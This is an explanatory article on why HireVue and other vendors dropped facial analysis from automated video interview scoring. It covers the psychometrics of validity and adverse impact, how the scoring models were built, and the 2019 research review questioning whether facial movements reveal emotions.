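# Why vendors abandoned facial analysis in hiring and what forced the retreat

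## What video interview scoring claims to measure

Video interview scoring software turns a job applicant's recorded answers into a score or a rank. For years HireVue, a Salt Lake City company and the largest seller of such software, included applicants' facial movements in that score. In January 2021 it announced that it had dropped the feature. It said visual analysis "no longer significantly added value to the assessments", according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, a news report from SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff.

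### The recorded interview

In a one-way video interview, the applicant reads or hears a set question, records an answer with no interviewer present, and moves on to the next question. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), applicants choose when to record, can use a computer, tablet or phone, and can have more than one attempt at a question. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) reports that applicants in 2020 first watched a short video about the process and could record a timed practice answer that nobody else would see. ORCAA is a consultancy that HireVue hired for an algorithmic audit, an outside review of a scoring system against stated criteria, often paid for by the system's maker. The auditors heard that some applicants did not understand what the assessment was "looking for" or where it fitted into the hiring process.

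The employer receives recordings of all the applicants answering the same questions. Recruiters can watch them whenever they like, or the employer can pay for software that scores them first. This appeals to employers that interview many people. Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, told SHRM that some customers interviewed thousands of people a day across hundreds of shops.

How recruiters use the score depends on how the employer sets up the system. HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022) gives an example with three score bands. The recruiter watches the recordings in the top band and then advances, holds or rejects each applicant, and watches the middle band only if more applicants are needed. In the case ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the employer rejected the lowest-ranked, and a human reviewer looked at those in between.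 HireVue describes its scores as one input to a decision that belongs to the employer. That may be right legally, but in the ORCAA case the score alone determined which applicants were rejected at the bottom of the ranking.

HireVue sold two kinds of scored assessment. Pre-built assessments rated general competencies, and the version ORCAA audited covered eight, including dependability, adaptability and willingness to learn. Custom assessments used a model trained on an employer's own staff to predict an outcome that employer cared about, such as sales, length of service or performance reviews.

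### Hosting, identifying and inferring

Public debate about these products has tended to confuse hosting a video, identifying a face, and inferring a person's qualities from how the face moves.

Hosting a video interview involves no judgement by software. In an undated statement on bias, from the period when it still scored faces, HireVue wrote that its basic video product had hosted more than seven million interviews without any AI analysis, and that scoring was an optional extra that only some customers used. Many people who recorded a HireVue interview in those years and assumed an algorithm was judging their smile were probably assessed only by a recruiter.

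Facial recognition, in the narrow sense, means identifying a person by the face, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Facial analysis means measuring facial movement or expression to infer something about a person, and it doesn't require identifying them. HireVue called its feature visual analysis. In the same statement on bias, it denied using facial recognition but said that it used "expression recognition". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, called the feature facial recognition and the denial deceptive (EPIC, 2021). Some regulators also use "facial recognition" for both, and the dispute over the term later became a legal one.

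The narrow sense of "facial analysis", which excludes facial recognition, is more useful because the two technologies fail in different ways. A recognition system fails by mistaking one person for another, and anyone with a photograph and a name can catch the mistake. When a facial analysis system rates a dependable person as undependable, no photograph can show that the rating is wrong.

Trait inference means estimating a lasting quality of this sort from recorded behaviour. It can use words, tone of voice or a mixture, without analysing the face, and vendors have sold all of these versions. HireVue's current interview scoring transcribes the speech, passes the text through a language model, and rates the answer against a competency. The company says it now ignores facial expression, body language, background and tone of voice. HireVue therefore dropped facial analysis but kept trait inference,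 and the tests that follow apply to a score based on words just as they do to one based on facial movements.

### From a movement to a meaning

Researchers usually describe facial movements with facial action units, a standard coding of visible muscle movements that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. In action unit 4, the brow lowerer, muscles pull the eyebrows down and together so that the person appears to frown. A trained coder or a program records the movement and its strength, but not what the person felt. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told SHRM that the company's software formerly evaluated movements such as a furrowed brow and a smile.

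Suppose a program reports that an applicant lowered their brow twenty seconds into an answer about a difficult customer. One claim is that the brow did go down. Someone can check this by going through the recording frame by frame, and may find that the program was wrong because the light was poor or a headscarf covered part of the forehead. Error rates may also differ between groups. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019), a study of what vendors disclose about their products, cites research that found such gaps by gender and race in commercial facial analysis software.

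The other claim is that the lowered brow means something about the applicant. It might come from irritability, which would matter in a shop, but it might equally come from concentration, a window reflected in the screen, or the effort of recalling the customer in question. Reviewing the frames cannot settle the cause, since every frame is consistent with all of these. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics and a former human-resources manager, told SHRM that categorising an expression correctly is hard to begin with, "let alone inferring traits from it".

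HireVue's statement on bias said the company had tested its expression recognition on people of many cultures and ethnicities. Such testing is worthwhile, but it bears almost entirely on whether the software detects facial movements correctly. Even perfect detection of lowered brows would not show whether they indicate irritability.

HireVue's custom assessments did not depend on knowing what a lowered brow means. The vendor recorded the employer's current staff answering the questions, found which features of the recordings went with good job performance, and scored new applicants on those features. This replaced a psychological claim with a statistical one, which has the advantage of being testable. Raghavan and colleagues were uneasy about this approach. A correlation that nobody can explain may not hold over time or for new people, and the data come only from people the employer hired,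 so they contain nothing about how rejected applicants would have performed.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. If an applicant records the same interview on Monday and again on Thursday, the two scores should be close, and so should the scores that two raters give to one recording. HireVue argues that its models are "completely consistent" because the same algorithm scores every answer. Any fixed program is consistent in this sense, even one that gives everyone the same score. Applicants need a score that stays about the same when the lighting, the day or the phrasing changes. Reliability also limits prediction, because a score cannot correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. If the Monday and Thursday scores correlate at 0.5, the highest possible correlation with job performance is about 0.71.

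Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces the federal ban on discrimination at work, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures together with other federal agencies. The guidelines call for data showing that a test predicts, or significantly correlates with, important elements of job performance.

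A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Suppose five new employees have interview scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a year later their manager rates their work 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, respectively, where 5 is best. Both sets of numbers average 3. Multiplying each person's distance from the average on the score by their distance on the rating, then adding the five products, gives 3. If the ratings matched the scores exactly, the total would be 10, so the correlation is 3 divided by 10, or 0.30. Squaring the correlation gives 0.09, which means the score explains 9 percent of the variance in performance, or the spread between better and worse workers, and other factors account for the remaining 91 percent.

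In its 2026 guide for corporate buyers, HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between the scores its words-only models gave to 99,411 interview answers and the scores expert human raters gave to the same answers. The models' scores therefore account for about 48 percent of the variance in the raters' scores. The correlation shows that the software is a fair stand-in for a trained rater, but not how well the rater's opinion predicts job performance, for which a correlation of 0.69 would be astonishing. ORCAA used the same kind of benchmark in 2020, when it checked whether the pre-built models reproduced the scores that human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given.

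Besides criterion validity, the federal guidelines accept content validity, where the test is a sample of the job (a coding exercise for a programmer), and construct validity, where the test measures a characteristic that the job demands. A pre-built score for adaptability relies on construct validity, so it needs evidence that the software measures adaptability and separate evidence that adaptability matters in the job.

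Incremental validity is the predictive power that a new measure adds to what the employer already measures. It can be close to zero even when the new measure is predictive by itself. Suppose a score from an applicant's words correlates with performance at 0.30, as above, and a score from the face correlates with performance at 0.20. Separately, the word score explains 9 percent of the variance in performance and the face score explains 4 percent. If the two scores were uncorrelated, together they would explain 13 percent. But if they correlate with each other at 0.6, because people who give confident answers also look confident, together they explain 9.06 percent, so the face score adds only 0.06 percentage points.

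HireVue made a claim of this kind about its own feature. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do "align closely", that facial movement correlated with performance in certain customer-facing jobs, and that most of the time the information was unnecessary. In a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Parker said the feature was "adding some value for customers", though not enough to justify the concern. Both said, based on the company's own research, that faces predicted little that the words had not already covered.

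### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Most public assurances about these products concerned fairness between groups, which is measured differently. Adverse impact means a much lower selection rate for one protected group than for another, whether or not anyone intended it. Under the four-fifths rule in the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

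ORCAA's example is a test that 75 percent of men and 70 percent of women pass. Dividing 0.70 by 0.75 gives 0.93, which is above 0.80, so the test meets the rule. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women pass, the ratio is 0.67, so the test does not meet the rule.

The guidelines treat the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb. With ten applicants in each group, pass rates of 60 and 40 percent mean that six people passed in one group and four in the other. One different result in each group would close the gap, so missing the threshold with so few applicants may mean little. When the ratio meets the threshold, the gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. According to ORCAA, HireVue treated a ratio above 0.8 as reassuring only when there were at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall.

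The federal government is moving to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule. In June 2026 a Justice Department opinion concluded that they were inconsistent with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, and on 31 July the government's personnel office removed them from its own hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has sent its repeal to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. Lawyers at Ogletree Deakins stress that Title VII still allows private plaintiffs and state agencies to challenge a test with an unjustified disparate impact, so employers have reason to keep computing the ratio.

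A score can meet the four-fifths rule and still predict nothing about job performance, because the rule only compares the rates at which groups pass. A lottery that passed 60 percent of applicants at random, for example, would pass men and women at about the same rate over large numbers. The ratio of their pass rates would be close to 1, but the applicants who passed would be no better at the job than those who failed.

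The law did little to close this gap, because it made validity mainly a defence. An employer whose test has an adverse impact can justify it by showing that the test is valid for the job. Under the guidelines, agencies will not usually expect employers to validate the parts of a hiring process that has no adverse impact overall. As Raghavan and colleagues observed, a vendor that keeps its clients above the four-fifths threshold therefore also spares them the legal need for a rigorous validation study, and how to validate becomes a business decision. HireVue was one of several vendors that tested models for adverse impact and then removed the features responsible or gave them less weight. When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 assessment vendors in April 2019, they found that HireVue's cited the four-fifths rule, but they recorded no information there on how the company validated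 its scores.

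## 2014 to 2019: how facial scoring was built and sold

For its first ten years, HireVue's software hosted interviews but did not score them. Mark Newman founded the company in Utah in 2004, and few employers wanted webcam interviews at first. In *Predict Your Next Hire with Hirevue*, Newman (2014) recalled that "people thought we were crazy" and that HireVue sold two interviews in its first year.

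### From hosting to scoring

HireVue first raised venture capital in 2009 and took in another $5 million in July 2010, according to FinSMEs (2013). In August 2012 it announced $22 million, consisting of $17 million in equity and an increased credit line (HireVue, 2012). Sequoia Capital led a $25 million round in October 2013. Fox Business' *HireVue raises $25M, working to disrupt the hiring process* reported that the staff had grown from three in 2009 to 140 by then.

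Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, dated the company's machine-learning work to 2012 in *Reducing Bias and Widening the Candidate Pool* (2018). He traced the idea to a complaint from customers that many employers required a separate test as well as an interview, and good applicants dropped out at the test. HireVue wanted one recording to serve as both the interview and the test.

HireVue Insights, an add-on to the company's interview platform, went on sale on 23 July 2014. HireVue (2014) described software that examined 15,000 attributes and scored each applicant by comparison with the employer's current top performers. The company had developed it on more than three million recorded answers. Insights also scored interviewers by checking how well their past ratings matched later hiring and performance. In a HireVue release on its 2014 results, Newman promised employers a view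 of "attitude, ambition, personality and communication style", which amounts to trait inference.

HireVue later sold the scoring as HireVue Assessments. Its industrial psychologists worked with the client's to choose about six questions, and candidates' recorded answers replaced a multiple-choice test of a hundred or more questions. *Solution Provider Profile* (2017), a description of the company by the analyst firm Brandon Hall Group, gives a cost of $40,000 to $50,000 for an employer filling 100 positions a year. An employer could start plain video interviewing within a week, but a scoring model took 90 days to six months to set up.

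### Clients, hosted interviews and scored interviews

In June 2015 HireVue raised $45 million in a round led by Technology Crossover Ventures. The round brought its total funding to $93 million, and the company expected $50 million in sales that year, according to *HireVue recruits $45 million, expands into talent coaching* (Clancy, 2015). In September 2019 the private-equity firm Carlyle agreed to become the majority investor for an undisclosed sum. Carlyle's announcement gave separate totals for interviews and assessments, as did The Washington Post's investigation the following month, *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019).

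| Date | Clients | Interviews hosted | Assessments or people scored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | about 500 | – | – | Clancy |
| February 2017 | over 600 | – | – | Brandon Hall Group |
| May 2018 | – | – | nearly 1 million assessments | Larsen |
| September 2019 | over 700 | over 10 million | 1 million assessments | The Carlyle Group |
| October 2019 | over 700, with over 100 using scoring | nearly 12 million | over 1 million people | The Washington Post |

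The assessment totals for 2018 and 2019 are hard to reconcile. HireVue said in September 2019 that it delivered over 150,000 assessments every 90 days. That pace would have added several hundred thousand to the 2018 total, so the 2019 total was probably out of date or rounded down. The 90-day rate is a better guide to the balance between interviews and assessments. The platform hosted a million interviews in the same 90 days, so there were about 15 assessments for every 100 interviews. If HireVue counted the platform's games and technical challenges as assessments, software scored an even smaller share of the videos.

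Some well-known clients used the video interviews without the automated scoring. Goldman Sachs had roughly 50,000 video interviews stored but did not use the automated assessments, and the Post corrected its article because the bank had first told it otherwise. Even Carlyle used only the video interviews for its own hiring while it was buying control of the company. One of its managing directors said the firm "will look to deploy AI-driven candidate assessments over time".

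Brandon Hall Group named Montage as HireVue's main competitor in 2017, along with free video services such as Skype. The Post named two others: VCV, whose software analysed applicants' voices and answers in phone interviews, and AllyO, whose recruiting bot texted applicants. Unilever used Pymetrics, which assessed applicants through short computer games, alongside HireVue. None of these descriptions mentions facial scoring.

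### How HireVue built a scoring model

*Train, Validate, Re-train* (Larsen, 2018) describes how HireVue built a custom assessment. Its psychologists studied the job, then chose the competencies it required, the questions that would bring them out, and a measure of success, such as sales against quota, customer satisfaction, call length or the annual review. The choice of measure matters because a phone system records the length of a call, but an annual review is a manager's opinion, and a model fitted to reviews predicts whom managers will rate highly, whether or not they are right. HireVue's statement on bias said that the assessments did not predict the opinion of hiring managers, but those fitted to annual reviews did predict the opinions of the managers who wrote the reviews.

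Next, people whose performance the employer already knew recorded answers to the questions. Larsen told the Post that these were current workers in the same job, "the entire spectrum, from high to low achievers". Earlier accounts differ. The 2014 launch announcement described them as top performers, and Brandon Hall Group described them as past applicants whom the employer had hired successfully. A model needs data on poor performers too. If nine in ten of the best salespeople smile often, an employer can conclude nothing from that until it knows how many of the worst do.

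The software then turned each recording into features, which are numbers describing what the person said and did. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organisational psychologist, told the Post that a standard half-hour interview could yield up to 500,000 data points. They came from the person's words, voice and facial action units. The facial action units could make up 29 percent of a score.

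*Model-driven candidate sorting* (Larsen and Taylor, 2015), a patent that HireVue applied for in February 2014, describes software that splits a recording into bursts of speech by tracking its loudness through moving averages. The software measures the bursts and the gaps between them, then calculates the ratio between their typical lengths. It compares the sound frequencies of the bursts to see how often the speaker repeats themselves, and it can count filler words and grammatical errors from a transcript. The video features listed include smiling, confusion, agitation, eye movement, background clutter, and even heart rate, which a program can estimate by amplifying tiny changes in a video. The patent also lists the applicant's browser, typing speed, and social media profiles. Companies draft patents broadly to keep competitors out, so the list shows what HireVue considered measuring and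 is not evidence that its product measured heart rates.

HireVue's figures for the number of data points varied. It advertised 15,000 attributes in 2014. Its help page for employers listed around 25,000 when the software still scored facial expressions and eye movements. HireVue kept that figure when it later rewrote the page to say it scored only language, so the number was probably never a careful count.

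To fit the model, Larsen and Taylor put the features in a table, X, with a row for each past applicant and a column for each feature. They divide every column by its largest value so that the features are on similar scales. A list, y, holds each past applicant's outcome. The simplest method they give is least squares, which finds the weights β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual outcomes. To score a new applicant, the software multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

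This formula fails when there are more features than people. With 25,000 features and a few hundred employees, countless sets of weights would match every employee's outcome exactly, nearly all by coincidence. HireVue would have had to discard most of the features or use a method that limits the weights. Either way, only a test on people left out of the fitting can show whether the model predicts anything.

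Larsen and Taylor ran a test of this kind on 500 interviews from several employers. They fitted the model to a random 80 percent and used it to predict the reviewer's verdict on the other 20 percent, coded as 1 for no, 2 for maybe and 3 for yes. They called the results "much better than random". The features they print for the example all describe sound. The test is decent evidence that software can predict a recruiter's verdict, but it is not evidence about whether facial movements predict job performance.

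After fitting a model, HireVue checked it for adverse impact by gender, race and age. *Hirevue Assessments and Preventing Algorithmic Bias* (Larsen, 2018) gives the example of a company whose best technical support staff tend to speak slowly. If men speak slowly more often than women do, the model will favour men. HireVue would remove the speech-speed feature, then refit and retest the model until the gap closed. Larsen argued that a model can stay accurate after such removals because an interview has so many other data points. But if the remaining features can make up for the lost information about performance, they can also make up for the lost information about gender. The number of words in a two-minute answer, for example, measures nearly the same thing as speech speed, so repeated testing is a better safeguard than removing features.

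HireVue also applied for a patent in 2016 on a different remedy, which Justia's *Patents Assigned to HireVue* summarises. The method changes how much each person's prediction error counts during training, based on their protected group, instead of removing features.

Once the model went live, recruiters saw a list of applicants with scores and could play any recording. According to the Post, the software also produced a report on competencies such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", and sorted applicants into high, medium and low tiers by likelihood of success. Employers could still pursue people in the bottom tier, but several told the Post they mostly focused on the applicants the system ranked highest.

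### One applicant, as an illustration

Ruth is an invented applicant for a job taking phone reservations at an invented hotel chain. The numbers are also invented, and the model has only three features, far fewer than a real one would have.

The chain has 300 reservation agents, good and bad, who have all recorded answers to the same six questions. Their latest annual reviews average 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. The software measures how many supportive words each agent uses, how fast the agent talks, and how often the agent smiles, which it detects as action unit 12, the movement that pulls up the corners of the lips. It expresses each feature in standard deviations, a measure of how far people typically fall from the average. For each standard deviation above the average, the fitted model adds 0.3 to the predicted review for supportive words, subtracts 0.2 for speed of speech, and adds 0.2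 for smiling.

Ruth uses more supportive words than the average agent, talks faster and smiles less, each by one standard deviation. Her predicted review is 3.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 2.9. The chain puts predictions of 3.2 or more in the top tier and those below 3.0 in the bottom tier, so this model would place her in the bottom tier.

HireVue tests the model before anyone uses it. On this staff, women talk faster than men on average, and the model would pass 60 percent of men and 42 percent of women. The ratio is 0.70, below four-fifths, so HireVue drops speech speed and refits the model. In the new model, the weight on supportive words stays at 0.3 and the weight on smiling rises to 0.25. Ruth's prediction becomes 3.0 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 3.05, which puts her in the middle tier. If the chain can fill its vacancies from the top tier, nobody watches her recording.

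If she had smiled as much as the average agent, she would have scored 3.3 and reached the top tier. Guests who phone to book a room cannot see her face. People who smile on camera may also sound warmer on the phone, but if so, scoring the face would add little predictive value beyond scoring the voice. The Post reported that Hilton used HireVue's system to hire for this sort of work, including reservation and call centre jobs.

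### Why present staff set the pattern

HireVue's model ranked applicants by how closely they resembled the employees who did well. The Post wrote that the best candidates ended up "looking and sounding like" those employees. When most of the staff come from one group, most of the employees who do well will too, even if the reviews are free of prejudice, so the model favors applicants who resemble that group.

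Suppose 270 of the 300 agents share one background, 30 share another, and both groups have the same average review. In the larger group, each extra standard deviation of smiling goes with a review 0.25 higher. Smiling is unrelated to how well members of the smaller group work, and they smile one standard deviation less on average, perhaps because people smile less at strangers where they grew up. A line fitted to all 300 has a slope of about 0.21, so the model's predicted reviews average about 0.21 lower for the smaller group, although both groups work equally well. That difference is wider than the whole middle tier in Ruth's hotel chain.

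A test for adverse impact might catch this if HireVue tests for the smaller group and the group has enough members. Thirty people is below the minimum of 50 per group that ORCAA later reported. Larsen wrote that HireVue trained its models on people from the same culture as the applicants, and cited a separate model for Japan. That approach helps with differences between countries, but it helps less at a call centre in a large American city, where the staff and applicants come from many cultures.

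People whose faces or voices differ because of a disability are even harder to protect this way, because an employer may have only one or two on its staff. In August 2018, HireVue applied for a patent on a method for this problem. According to the summary on Justia, the software finds the features that distinguish interviewees with a disability, applies that pattern to the data of someone without it, and checks how the job performance score changes. If the score drops, the model is penalising signs of the disability. The method needs recordings from enough disabled people to find the pattern.

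HireVue also acknowledged on the rewritten help page that some answers, such as those full of technical jargon, are so unusual that the algorithm "won't know how to score them". The company expected this to be very rare, but it is most likely to happen to applicants who are least like the people in the training data.

### Academic work on nonverbal cues

Researchers outside the company worked on the same problem in these years and published their methods and sample sizes. Nearly all of these researchers predicted what people thought of an interview.

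*I Would Hire You in a Minute*, which Nguyen and Gatica-Perez presented in November 2015, used 62 recorded interviews for a real temporary job persuading people in the street to take part in psychology experiments. Human-resources professionals watched the recordings and rated each applicant from 1 to 10. Software measured speaking time, pauses, pitch, loudness and body movement, but not facial expressions. Its predictions from a single question and answer explained up to 34 percent of the variance in the professionals' ratings, about as much as the predictions of human judges who saw the same clip. The applicants' voices predicted the ratings best.

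All 62 applicants got the job, whatever the raters thought of them. The researchers could therefore have run an unusually good test of job performance by counting how many passers-by each person went on to persuade, but the study predicted only the raters' impressions.

*Automated Video Interview Judgment on a Large-Sized Corpus Collected Online*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, reviewed earlier projects before adding a larger study. One project used 138 recordings of practice interviews with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It predicted ratings of excitement, friendliness and engagement with correlations of 0.75 or higher, but the ratings came from nine online workers who watched the videos. Two more collections covered 106 students in India and 36 people in the United States. None of these projects had a real job to fill, except the one with 62 interviews for the street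 job.

Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the testing company ETS, collected 1,891 video answers from 260 online workers across the United States. Five experienced raters judged each speaker's personality and whether they would hire that person for an entry-level office job. The researchers trained software to separate the higher-rated half from the lower-rated half and measured its accuracy on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. With the words alone, the software scored about 0.8 for personality and 0.66 for the hiring recommendation. With the voice alone, it scored 0.63 for hiring. With the video features, which included head position, gaze and 18 facial action units, it scored only about 0.55 on three of the personality traits and did no better than chance on hiring.

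A study with none of HireVue's commercial interest found that faces were of little use even for predicting raters' impressions, which should be easier because the raters could see the faces. Nguyen and Gatica-Perez summarise earlier psychological research that found interviewers tend to favour applicants who smile more and make more eye contact. If that is right, software that copies interviewers may reward smiling without any evidence that smilers do the job better. In 2019, emotion researchers went further and questioned whether a facial movement has a fixed meaning at all.

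### The case for buying it

The best argument for HireVue's product was the weakness of human interviewers, who ask different people different questions, lose concentration, and favour people who resemble them. Larsen called their judgement the "ultimate black box" and told the Post that employers reject people all the time for how they look. A HireVue white paper cited research that structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, are among the better predictors of job performance. Larsen and Taylor cited studies in which a simple model of an expert's judgements beat the expert. A model can do this because it applies the expert's usual weights every time, while the expert sometimes lapses.

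The argument is sound but incomplete, because employers get that structure from the hosted interview alone, whoever scores the answers. A model trained to imitate an interviewer removes the interviewer's lapses but keeps any consistent prejudices. If a recruiter always marks down a foreign accent, the model will too. HireVue's answer was to train its models on job performance and test them for adverse impact. In February 2019 it added an expert advisory board and a set of ethical principles for AI (HireVue, 2019).

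Hilton was a prominent example of faster hiring. Best Practice AI's *Hilton Hotels and Resorts improves hire rates by 40%*, which quotes HireVue's case study, reports that applicants used to take a test of more than 100 questions. It often took over an hour, many gave up, and Hilton needed about six weeks to fill a training class of 25. After a single video assessment replaced the test and the other steps, filling a class took five days. HireVue (2022) was still advertising the result years later, along with a 40 percent rise in the share of interviewed applicants whom Hilton hired.

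The saving in time is plausible, but it came from merging several steps into one, and random scores would have been just as quick. The hiring rate measures how often Hilton's recruiters said yes, and they could see the scores. Hilton's head of recruitment told the Post that they rarely needed to look beyond the applicants the system ranked highly. The rise in the rate therefore shows that recruiters accepted the software's choices, but not how well those people performed in the job.

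Unilever received 250,000 applications for 800 places on its graduate programme. HireVue's case study reports that the assessments filtered out up to 80 percent of the candidates, that Unilever saved over £1 million in a year, and that new hires were 16 percent more diverse. The Post reported savings of 100,000 hours of interviewing and roughly $1 million in recruiting costs a year. The Post's two figures probably measure different things, because together they imply that an hour of interviewing cost Unilever only $10, which seems too little for a recruiter's time.

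Business Insider's *Consumer goods giant Unilever has been hiring employees using brain games* gives a fuller account of the programme in North America from July 2016 to June 2017. Unilever had stopped relying on campus visits and résumés and advertised on Facebook and LinkedIn instead. Applicants first played 12 Pymetrics games, and only those whose results fitted the job went on to a HireVue interview. Applications doubled to 30,000 and came from 2,600 universities instead of 840. Hires of non-white applicants rose by 10 percent, while the balance between men and women hardly changed. Leena Nair, Unilever's head of human resources, credited HireVue's system with steering managers away from hiring "mini-mes", but a company that recruits from three times as many universities could expect more varied hires with any method of scoring. The figures cover the whole redesign, so they cannot isolate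 HireVue's effect.

The closest thing Unilever had to a measure of accuracy was its final round, a day of simulated work at one of its offices. Managers made offers to 80 percent of the people who reached it, up from 63 percent. Simulated work is closer to the job than an interview is, so the rise is mild evidence that the early stages chose better people. The games, or having twice as many applicants to choose from, might also explain the rise. Neither company's figures covered how the new employees performed on the job.

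In its statement on bias, HireVue said its approach had been "proven to be measurably more accurate" than human evaluators at predicting performance, but it gave no figures. In 2014, Newman suggested that employers could raise their hiring success rate from 50 percent to 90 percent or more.

If half of all applicants would succeed in a job and an employer hires only the top-scoring tenth, a score that correlates with job performance at 0.30 would raise the share of hires who succeed to about 71 percent. This assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. The improvement would be worth paying for, but reaching 90 percent would require a correlation of about 0.60, far higher than employers can normally expect from any kind of interview. Even in its admiring profile, Brandon Hall Group suggested that more employers would adopt the scoring if HireVue validated it on a larger scale.

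## 2019: the scientific objections to judging people by their faces

In July 2019, Barrett, Adolphs and three colleagues published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of whether anyone can tell what people feel from how their faces move. The review was about emotion in general, but HireVue was then scoring job applicants on the same facial movements.

### What the Barrett review found

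Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author, is a psychologist at Northeastern University. Her co-authors were Ralph Adolphs of the California Institute of Technology; Stacy Marsella of Northeastern and the University of Glasgow; Aleix Martinez, a computer vision researcher at Ohio State University; and Seth Pollak, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, commissioned the review, and Barrett was the association's president when it appeared. According to the association's *Members in the Media*, the five came from rival theoretical camps, spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies, and weren't sure at the start that they would agree.

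"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" covers anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In the "common view" it examines, each of these emotions has its own facial pattern. The pattern for anger, for example, is a scowl, which combines action units 4, 5, 7 and 23. In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to provoke an emotion, such as a short film clip, ask them how they feel, and code their facial movements.

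The review's largest pooled analysis of how people move their faces during emotions covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the facial movements and the strength of the emotion was 0.31. In her public statements, Barrett tended to use scowling as the example. She said people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, while Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35 percent for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls.

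People also use facial expressions to communicate with each other. Researchers filmed judo fighters who had just won a match, and only 8 of 55 gave the cheek-raising smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. All eight were interacting with somebody at the time. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. An applicant in a one-way video interview has nobody to smile at, so a straight face may reflect being alone more than the applicant's mood. HireVue trained its models on staff who had recorded answers in the same way, which helps, but some people find it much easier than others to perform for a camera.

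An employer who sees a scowl needs to know how often a scowling person is angry. The studies in the review could rarely establish this, because most did not report how often people make the expression without feeling the emotion. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants are angry during an answer and a quarter of them, 10 people, scowl. If a tenth of the other 960 scowl because they are concentrating, that adds 96 people, so only 10 of the 106 scowling applicants, or about 9 percent, are angry. Even if every angry applicant scowled, the share would rise only to 29 percent. The 40 and the tenth are invented, but a vendor would need the real numbers before treating a scowl as a warning.

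Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in remote, small-scale societies move their faces during emotions, so nobody knew how often they make the expected expressions. Researchers had instead tested how people in different cultures interpret faces. In a pooled analysis of 87 experiments with more than 22,000 people, viewers chose the expected emotion 72 to 93 percent of the time when the person pictured came from their own culture, and 58 to 88 percent when the person came from another. Nearly all these experiments showed posed faces and had viewers choose from a short list of emotion words. Agreement fell when people could answer in their own words.

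Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, though it supposedly shows fear. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, only 12 of the 27 people with little outside contact reliably matched that face to a story about fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) concludes that people learn from their culture what facial movements mean.

The review also covered software that detects action units. On well-lit, front-on, posed pictures, the best programs agreed with expert coders at least 90 percent of the time. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs trained on a million images coded everyday pictures with less than 83 percent accuracy. Even that figure overstates their performance, because a program that never reports a rare movement can be right most of the time. The programs scored below 0.65 on F1, a stricter measure that runs from 0 to 1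 and combines the share of reported movements that were real with the share of real movements that the program reported. Videos that applicants record on phones in their bedrooms are more like the everyday pictures than the laboratory ones.

The authors concluded that it is "not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile". They described efforts to read people's inner states from the face alone as "at best incomplete", and thought technology companies might be asking the wrong question. They did not rule out a better method, which would combine many kinds of measurement and follow the same person through many situations, whereas HireVue had one recording of a stranger. In a press release, the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), they said that software companies use to track applicants' faces might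 detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning.

### Movement, emotion, trait, performance

A vendor that judges character from faces relies on three inferences: from a facial movement to an emotion, from the emotion to a lasting trait, and from the trait to job performance. If an applicant's brow drops during an answer about a difficult customer, the judgment is sound only if the movement shows annoyance, the annoyance shows that the applicant is an irritable person, and irritable people do the job worse.

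Barrett and colleagues tested the inference from facial movement to emotion and found it weak. They did not test whether a feeling during an interview indicates a lasting trait, or whether traits predict job performance. The first of these inferences also looks doubtful, since many people who are usually calm get nervous in job interviews. The second has the most support of the three, because workplace psychologists have traditionally built their tests around traits that research had already linked to good results, as Raghavan and colleagues point out.

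If facial movement is related to job performance only through emotion and then trait, the correlation between movement and performance is roughly the product of three correlations: movement with emotion, emotion with trait, and trait with performance. The review puts the first at 0.31. If the other two are each 0.5, which is generous, the product is about 0.08, and facial movement would explain about 0.6 percent of the variance in performance. If they are each 0.3, the product is about 0.03.

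HireVue could avoid this argument because its custom assessments relied on any pattern that went with good performance, without having to name an emotion. The Barrett review does not refute that approach, since it did not examine job performance, but it removes a reason to expect such a pattern. Under the professional principles for employment tests, a test's maker should explain why a score would relate to the job, and "emotions show on the face" had been the obvious explanation.

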